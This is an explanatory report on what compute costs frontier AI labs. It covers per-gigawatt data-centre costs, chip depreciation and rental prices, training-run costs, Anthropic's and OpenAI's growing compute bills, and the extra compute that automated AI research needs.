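# Affordability of Compute for Frontier AI Scaling and Automated AI Research

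## What compute is used for and what "affordable" means

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is the biggest expense of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Labs have improved their models largely by using more compute every year, and the capacity they plan to add costs far more than their present profits could pay for. More recently, labs have been handing more and more of their research to AI agents, which run on the same expensive chips, so this shift also depends on whether labs can find the money.

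### Operations, chips and gigawatts

Training a model, or getting an answer from one, requires a vast number of additions and multiplications. Engineers call each one a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the most direct measure of how much compute a single job uses. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Specialised AI chips do this arithmetic many operations at a time. Nvidia's are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. Since one chip may be several times as fast as another, the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power, so analysts convert it into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the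 result by the number of chips. A TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, and chips in use fall well short of them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the main stages of training achieve only 15 to 35% of a chip's peak.

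Large purchases of compute are usually measured in gigawatts (billions of watts), because chips can't run without power. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as the chips inside it.

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 920,000 per gigawatt. Two years earlier the ratio was closer to 500,000 because chips did less work per watt. Gigawatts therefore understate the growth in OpenAI's compute, which rose about seventeenfold in those two years while its power supply rose about ninefold.

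An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training. At a quarter of that speed, OpenAI's late-2025 fleet could in principle have repeated all of GPT-4o's training in 6 to 32 hours, so most of the fleet's time must go to other things.

### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the released version of a model, is the part the public hears about, but it accounts for a small part of compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for inference, which means running trained models. Denain and Wu calculate that final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion. They found similar shares at two far smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances before going public, with 12.3% at Z.ai and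 22.6% at MiniMax.

Most of the remaining research money went to experiments. A lab tries an idea on small models, then on larger ones, and drops most ideas before the end. It also generates training data and trains models that it never releases. The percentages are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

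Inference for customers earns money. Using Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and had more demand than it could serve. Under those conditions, using a chip for research means giving up revenue from customers, a cost that is not included in the research spending shown in the accounts.

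The remaining use is inference for the lab's own research agents, which are AI models that write code, launch experiments and monitor them. This is technically the same activity as answering a customer, but financially it belongs with research because nobody outside the company pays for it, and the accounts do not list it separately. This use is no longer trivial. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own reporting that by November 2026 its research organisation was getting 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

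Research compute, in what follows, means all of this except the serving of customers. Experimental compute means only the trial runs.

### Who pays whom

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, mostly from the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), the very large cloud and internet companies that build most AI data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to such companies and use their parents' chips. The owner pays the capital expenditure, the money for lasting assets such as chips and buildings, which is about $38 billion up front for one gigawatt, while the lab pays rent over years. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy among Anthropic's costs.

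The owners in turn pay the chip designers. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, while Google gets its TPUs with help from the chip company Broadcom. Almost all of these designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

Owners who do not want to pay for all their compute in cash can borrow. Typically, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys chips and leases them to a lab, whose payments service the debt. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes such deals for Anthropic, in which Broadcom promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop.

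Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic pays both to rent compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models, through marketplaces that brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and offer competing models. Some of a cloud company's sales may therefore be paid for with money it invested, which is why critics call these deals circular.

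### Four tests of "affordable"

People who disagree about whether AI spending is affordable are often answering different questions.

The simplest test of affordability, the revenue test, is whether revenue covers the bill. Anthropic passed it in the second quarter of 2026 with an operating profit of $974 million, but reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A $2 billion non-cash charge accounts for that loss, so the result depends partly on whether such charges count. It also depends on which bill is meant, because a quarter's accounts include only the compute that suppliers have already delivered.

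Chips and buildings have to exist before they can earn anything, so somebody must advance the money. A company passes the lending test if someone is willing to do so. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan when its annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since supplied for the plan. A company can evidently pass this test based on revenue it does not have yet, at least when a richer supplier backs part of the debt.

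The growth test is about how long spending can keep rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Labs can grow faster than the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, and they have had room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Once labs can't take a larger share, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply, and that growth can speed up only if a larger part of the economy moves into chips and data centres.

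Finally, the next-dollar test is whether one more dollar of compute brings back more than a dollar (its marginal return). Average revenue per dollar of compute can't show this. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's average rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure mixes cheap capacity ordered long ago with the company's latest purchases. In the third quarter, Anthropic took on $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. That spending may still have paid off handsomely, since customers were waiting to be served.

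The next-dollar test is much harder to apply to research. An experiment earns nothing until it leads to a better model that goes on sale, and a rival may match that model within months. An experiment may also raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so that every later dollar spent on compute buys more.

Compute can be affordable by one test and unaffordable by another. Suppose a lab called Alder has revenue of $10 billion a year. It spends $3 billion on compute to serve customers, $5 billion on compute for research, and $1 billion on everything else. It passes the revenue test with $1 billion to spare, and on that record banks agree to finance next year's chips. However, the last $1 billion of research compute only brought Alder's new model out a few weeks sooner, which was worth $600 million in extra profit. Alder lost $400 million on that purchase,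 even though its average revenue per compute dollar is $1.25. It also plans to triple its compute bill every year. After five years the bill would be $1.9 trillion, about twice what the world is on course to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026. That growth matters for projections of Alder's progress into the 2030s, but not for the banks financing next year's chips.

Suppose instead that Alder's revenue were only $7 billion and it had customers waiting because it lacked the chips to serve them. It would lose $2 billion a year and fail the revenue test. But if each additional dollar spent on compute for those customers brought in three dollars, it would be a mistake for Alder to stop buying.

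Anthropic in mid-2026 looked more like the profitable Alder. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* cites the company's operating profit and large cash reserve, which support optimists, and its compute commitments, which support pessimists because the company can recoup them only if its annual revenue grows to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Automated research and its double need for compute

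Automated AI research is research in which AI systems do some or all of the work that human researchers once did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The automation can range from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI agents that carry out every stage.

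Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a six-level scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4, the AI leads. Anthropic has reported that more than 90% of its research and development work is at AL3 or above. The share that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and the company found no fully autonomous work.

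These are one company's ratings of its own work. Their average could understate automation if agents already lead every step in one narrow line of research while people remain involved nearly everywhere else. It could also overstate automation if a lab hands over most of its tasks but keeps the decisions that matter most for the budget. People at the labs still set the broad direction and approve major steps, such as an expensive training run.

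Automating a researcher's job replaces a salary with more spending on compute, because an agent needs chips to run on as well as the chips that any researcher needs for experiments. Chan and colleagues note that a lab can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its compute allows. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

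Experiments are harder to multiply than agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a lab with all the most brilliant people in the world, but a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than labs make today. If that is right, extra agents help mainly when they choose better experiments or need fewer of them, because agents and experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for research and runs 20,000 agents, each on its own chip, which leaves four chips per agent for experiments. If the lab doubles the number of agents, only one and a half chips per agent remain.

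## What a gigawatt of computing capacity costs

A lab uses the same data centres to run agents and experiments and to serve paying customers, so any estimate of its bill starts with the cost of building and running one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt data centre in the US costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, which is the running costs plus a yearly share of the upfront cost.

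### The purchase price

The gigawatt in this estimate is the power the computing equipment alone can draw. Epoch AI assumes the site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system of 72 chips, and adds networking, the building, cooling, a substation and fibre cables. It counts 24% of the equipment's price and 13% of the facility's price as a cost each year, for a total of $8.5 billion a year. Those figures imply that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion pays for servers and networking, and $14 billion for the building and its power and cooling.

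Electricity makes up only about 7% of the yearly total. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its rated power, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On these assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $590 million.

Nvidia's figures are higher. The Information reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. *OpenAI and Nvidia's $100B AI plan will require power* reports that Huang gave investors a range of $50 billion to $60 billion in August 2025, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's chips and systems. At the low end, that leaves about $15 billion for everything else, close to Epoch AI's $14 billion, so most of the disagreement is about the cost of the equipment.

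Newer hardware may explain much of it. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a gigawatt of the next system, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion. The estimate includes up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks alone come to $32 billion, not far below Huang's $35 billion.

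Other estimates are near $30 billion, some of them because they count a facility's total power rather than only the power for its servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, an earlier estimate, puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. Multiplying a site's total power by the server-power price therefore overstates its cost by nearly half. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, which works out to $32 billion per gigawatt.

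### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

Dividing $38 billion by five years gives $7.6 billion a year, but that leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money in the meantime. The annuity formula, which also sets the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage, includes it:

yearly payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the purchase price, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years the owner has to recover the money. At 8% over five years, the yearly payment is 25.05% of the price, or $9.5 billion. With running costs of $0.9 billion, the gigawatt costs about $10.4 billion a year.

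This calculation writes off the building as fast as the chips, although the building will outlast several generations of chips. The table's last column instead spreads the $14 billion cost of the facility over 15 years and only the $24 billion cost of equipment over the shorter period.

| Years of useful life for the chips | Everything written off over that period | Facility written off over 15 years |
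|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15.6 billion a year | $11.8 billion a year |
| 5 | $10.4 billion a year | $8.5 billion a year |
| 6 | $9.1 billion a year | $7.7 billion a year |

The yearly cost depends much more on how long the chips last than on how long the building does. If the chips last three years rather than six, the yearly cost rises by $4.1 billion, even with the building treated separately. Microsoft recently lengthened the accounting life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, as ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports, and the same change here would save only $0.3 billion a year. The middle column is still useful to a cautious lender, who may doubt that a half-empty AI data centre would find another tenant.

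The formula also counts costs only from the day the site opens. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and if the owner pays for the facility evenly over that time, interest adds about $1.1 billion to its price. Each month of delay costs more once the chips have arrived. A month without a grid connection then uses up a sixtieth of the equipment's five-year life, worth $400 million, and adds $160 million in interest.

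### Rents and the price of a chip-hour

A lab that rents also pays for the owner's profit. Many owners are neoclouds, younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They usually earn a yearly return in the teens on four- or five-year leases to AI labs, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps labs find chips. Using 15% instead of 8% in the formula raises the cost of a gigawatt to $12.2 billion a year. This is plausible, since long leases commonly cost $10 billion to $15 billion.

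SemiAnalysis' figure is about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for every 100 megawatts. A gigawatt therefore holds about 480,000 chips, which supply 4.2 billion chip-hours a year. Each chip-hour costs about $2.50 if the gigawatt costs $10.4 billion a year, and about $2.90 if it costs $12.2 billion. If a tenth of the hours go unsold, the cost per hour sold rises from $2.50 to $2.75.

These numbers are rough because Epoch AI priced the GB200, an earlier model than the GB300, and because the chip count depends on the power allowed for each chip. A rack of 72 chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. At that rate, a gigawatt would power between 510,000 and 600,000 chips, and each chip-hour would cost $2.00 to $2.30.

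Compute rented at short notice costs several times as much. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre of about 300 megawatts with more than 200,000 chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. That is equivalent to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, or roughly $8.50 per chip-hour. SpaceX charged smaller customers even more for Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the company recently cut that price from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Most of the difference between $2.50 and $10 is a premium for getting chips immediately.

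Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke in October 2026 of roughly $15 billion a gigawatt. This widely repeated figure fits the estimates above only as a yearly cost. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) treats it as the purchase price, but that would be half of even the low estimates.

### How long chips stay useful

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life by recording a yearly charge called depreciation. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the hyperscalers will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. They write chips off over five or six years, while Nvidia now releases a new design about every year. The choice of useful life has a large effect on reported profit. When Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, its depreciation for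 that year fell by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley. In the same month, Amazon shortened the useful life of part of its fleet from six years to five, according to IntuitionLabs.

Chips rarely wear out in that time. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites an American research cluster where only 0.36% of A100s (Nvidia's 2020 chip) and 0.82% of H100s needed replacing each year. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's record of interrupted training jobs, but most of the memory errors that cause such interruptions require only a restart. Google and Microsoft have retired working chips after seven to nine years.

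Chips are retired because of competition from better ones. Matsuoka separates the full cost of a chip, which includes its purchase price, from the marginal cost of keeping it running. On Matsuoka's assumptions, an H100 needs about 7 cents of electricity and 25 cents of other operating costs per hour, so an owner who has already paid for it should accept any rent above 32 cents an hour rather than switch it off.

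That changes when power is scarce, because the old chip then uses power that a new one could use. Replacing it pays once the new chip earns more profit per watt than the old one, even after counting the new chip's purchase price. However, many older halls can supply and cool only about 20 kilowatts per rack. That is enough for A100 servers, which draw 6.5 kilowatts each, but a Blackwell rack can't go in without a rebuild. Tom's Hardware gives this as one reason why A100s stay in service.

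Until late 2025, rents supported Burry's side. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and only $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The typical price then rose from $1.70 to $2.35 by March 2026. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that even A100s cost more than at the start of the year. Rents for every model it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined steadily over six years, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The neocloud CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

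Some old chips have lost value. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. These medians are less reliable than prices for a single model because the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month.

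The rents of 2026 are strong evidence against a three-year life for the A100 and H100. They are weaker evidence about a chip bought today, which has to earn its price back by 2031 or so, perhaps without a shortage to keep rents high. New capacity costs $10.4 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $1.30 per H100-equivalent hour if a gigawatt supports 920,000 H100-equivalents, as in OpenAI's late-2025 fleet. If new chips were plentiful, H100 rents should fall towards that level. The H100 would still easily cover its running costs, but an owner who had bought it expecting 2026 rents to last could lose money. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) likewise argues that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earned enough.

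Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates of useful life reasonable and thinks the bigger problem is that American accounting rules do not require companies to account for an asset's parts separately. Zeoli objects to spreading the depreciation charge evenly, because a chip earns most in its first years. If so, equal yearly charges would overstate profits while the chips are new, even if six years is the right useful life. For pricing compute, a useful life of five years is a fair central assumption, with three years as a test of what happens if the shortage ends.

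### What pushes the price down and up

Faster chips make computation cheaper. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% per year since 2023, so the same computation gets about a third cheaper each year. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so a projection from a single year of rapid improvement can be far off.

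Operators are also getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore served about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Raw compute measures only peak speed, so better memory or serving software can account for such a gain. If this pace and the 49% both continued, the hardware cost of a given amount of agent work would fall by roughly 60% a year.

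The cost of running a model also depends on how fully customers' requests occupy the chips. In a study that Matsuoka cites, this caused the cost of a million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) to range from $0.21 to $15.25 on identical H100s.

Memory does the most to push costs up. AI chips need fast memory to hold a model and the text it is working on, and memory's share of their component cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because chips carry more of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory prices have also increased, with SemiAnalysis reporting in 2026 a sixfold rise within a year.

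The 63% is a share of the cost of making the chip. It excludes Nvidia's profit, the rest of the server and the building, so a doubling of memory prices would raise the cost of a gigawatt by much less than 63%. But higher memory prices also have indirect effects. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned projects, which left fewer chips to rent. Matsuoka expects the cost of a computation to fall by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but by only 10% a year if the shortage lasts until 2030.

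Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, fell from 19% to 15% of component cost over the same two years. But total spending on components more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, so chip designers still paid more for packaging.

Power affects the cost of computing capacity mainly through construction and delay. Doubling the price of electricity would raise Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost of a gigawatt by only about 7%. But a site that can't get a grid connection has to buy its own generators, which the estimate leaves out, and turbines have become more expensive.

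All this raises the price of a gigawatt of capacity. At a 2026 event in Taipei, Nvidia said that the price had gone from $20–30 billion to $50–60 billion and would soon reach $80–100 billion, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*. Computation need not become more expensive as a result, since newer chips do more of it per watt. But if the price of a gigawatt doubles, it has to perform twice as many operations to keep the price per operation the same.

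When supply falls short, buyers first notice higher prices or longer waits. Providers seldom change their prices for chips rented by the hour, so those chips sell out, as they had by February 2026. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave had 4.2 gigawatts of power under contract that summer but only 1.5 gigawatts running. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that users willing to pay more will keep the strongest models, while everyone else will move to smaller, cheaper ones.

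The pressure eased slightly in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in a month, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX saw prices falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips with ordinary networking, while large, well-connected blocks were still getting more expensive. Frontier labs need those large blocks for their biggest training runs.

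## How fast the frontier labs' compute bill is growing

The largest training runs have a longer public record than the labs' other uses of compute, because developers used to publish how many chips a run used and for how long. This makes them a natural starting point for a projection, even though they account for a small part of the bill.

### The cost of a final training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the training costs of 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Their main method adds the value the hardware loses during a training run to the cost of electricity. It assumes that the hardware's value starts at the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and falls by about 28% a year from the chips' release. A cluster worth $400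 million at the start of a three-month run would add about $30 million to the cost of the model.

By this method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million, which belongs in a lab's running costs because the chips are later used for other work. But somebody had to spend about $800 million on the hardware before the run could start.

The cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier and colleagues checked this by multiplying each run's chip-hours by cloud rental prices. This roughly doubled the costs but gave nearly the same growth, 2.6-fold a year, or 2.5-fold in the paper's revised version. The estimate for any one model may be off by a factor of three to five, but an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate is more sensitive to the choice of models. It was 2.9-fold a year without the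 models that used Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to estimate.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, that rate would multiply the cost of a training run by 525, compared with 80 at 2.4-fold a year.

Costs grew more slowly than training compute, which rose about fivefold a year, because compute got cheaper:

5 (growth in compute) ÷ 3.5 (growth in cost) ≈ 1.4

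A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much training each year as the year before. If this year's run costs $100 million, a run five times as large would cost $500 million at this year's prices but about $350 million at next year's. The 1.4 is calculated from the other two numbers, so it includes any error in them, but it is close to the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar since 2023.

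Labs can spend more on a run by using a bigger cluster or using the same cluster for longer. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while frontier training runs got 1.4 times longer each year. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate for much longer, because a three-month run would become a year-long one in about four years, and newer chips and methods might overtake it before it finished.

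Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Matsuoka already assumes $1.5 billion for 2026, and projects $18 billion by 2030 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, or $38 billion if the memory shortage lasts. In both scenarios, training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, half the recent rate. If costs instead kept rising 3.5-fold a year from the same $1.5 billion, a run in 2030 would cost $225 billion, so the projection depends far more on how fast labs scale up than on memory prices.

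### What the final run leaves out

A lab can't budget for final runs alone, since they took only about a tenth to a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Nobody outside these companies knows exactly what the runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it with a formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

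Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. For most of the Chinese models, the peak is that of Nvidia's H800, just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. But Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15 to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 plausible, so the same run could cost between $12 million and $56 million.

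Timing adds to the uncertainty. Labs pay for research months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compare each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. For a lab whose spending triples every year, using a two-quarter lag instead would raise the share by about a third, because the same research budget would be matched with later, more expensive models.

The Chinese figures also have gaps. MiniMax's share of 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost $5 million or $51 million to train. Excluding that model lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's disclosure includes compute services bought from others but not hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

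Even with these gaps, the shares imply that research compute costs roughly four to ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. They counted the work on a single model, whereas Denain and Wu count everything a lab tried, including models it never released. The wider count is the right one for a budget because the lab also pays for failed work.

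### The whole bill

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies they rose from $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half of each year leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and about $2 billion for the same quarter of 2025. Third-quarter spending was therefore 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, compared with 3.8 times in the first half. Higher prices probably explain some of this acceleration, since Anthropic was buying expensive short-term capacity.

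Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If it averaged 1.25 gigawatts and the 2025 budget was about $17 billion, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt that year, which is within the usual range for long leases.

The $50 billion figure may be too low. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, puts OpenAI's research and development costs for one quarter at $8.6 billion, nearly four times its gross profit of $2.2 billion. That profit matches OpenAI's first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion and margin of 39%, which suggests the costs are for the first quarter. Serving customers would then have cost about $3.5 billion, and at that quarterly rate the two costs together come to $48 billion a year. This total includes salaries but leaves out any growth after March.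 The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills are not quite comparable. When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from cloud companies' sales of its models and did not pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. So OpenAI's bill for those years leaves out some of the computing done with its models.

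### How much goes to research

Serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, in Dagens PS, cites a Financial Times figure of about a quarter. Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled, but its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion.

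Part of that increase comes from Anthropic's own use of Claude, which includes running experiments and writing code. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of this use at list prices rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. The increase can't be used to project the bill, because list prices don't show what the use cost Anthropic and the January value may have been tiny.

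Research took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but only about half in 2025. The company's accounts give a roughly similar share for 2025. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, and that OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If both amounts were entirely for compute, research took 59% of the total.

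OpenAI has been planning for research to take a larger share again. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes projections from early 2026 that the company will spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. Research compute would cost $121 billion in 2028, according to Investor.bg, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on confidential documents. Press coverage quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* puts the cost at just over $25 billion in 2026 and shows it rising slightly from 2028 to 2029, then falling in 2030.

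If OpenAI still used a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2028, it would have about $12 billion for them. On Matsuoka's assumptions, a frontier run would cost $5 billion to $8 billion that year, so OpenAI could afford one or two. If costs instead kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost $18 billion, which is more than OpenAI would have for final runs.

Internal projections like these go out of date quickly. According to the same press coverage, Anthropic projected that its training spending would pass $30 billion only in 2029. But if research and internal use took two-thirds of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, as in the first half, Anthropic was already spending $26 billion a year on them. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and its July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to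 *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

### Two years ahead

The simplest projection multiplies today's spending by the yearly growth factor once for each year. Anthropic's spending would then reach $40 billion × 4 × 4, or $640 billion, by 2028. At half the pace, spending would take two years to grow as much as it now grows in one, so Anthropic's would quadruple only once by 2028.

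| | Spending in 2026 | 2028 at the current pace | 2028 at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (third quarter, annualized) | $40 billion | $640 billion | $160 billion |
| OpenAI (full year) | $50 billion | $450 billion | $150 billion |

At $10.4 billion a year per gigawatt, $640 billion would pay for about 60 gigawatts, roughly 30 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The two labs together would be spending more than $1 trillion a year, while Epoch AI estimates that global capital expenditure on AI is now close to $1 trillion. The current pace is therefore better treated as an upper bound than a forecast.

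Half the pace looks too slow for Anthropic's next year. It would mean spending about $62 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, but Anthropic has about $70 billion of commitments due in that period, nearly all of them for compute, according to Hindustan Times. Payments and expenses don't line up exactly, but $70 billion corresponds to growth of about 2.4-fold over the year. Fourfold growth would take about $100 billion, so Anthropic would have to buy a good deal more compute at short notice. Growth has much more room to slow in the second year.

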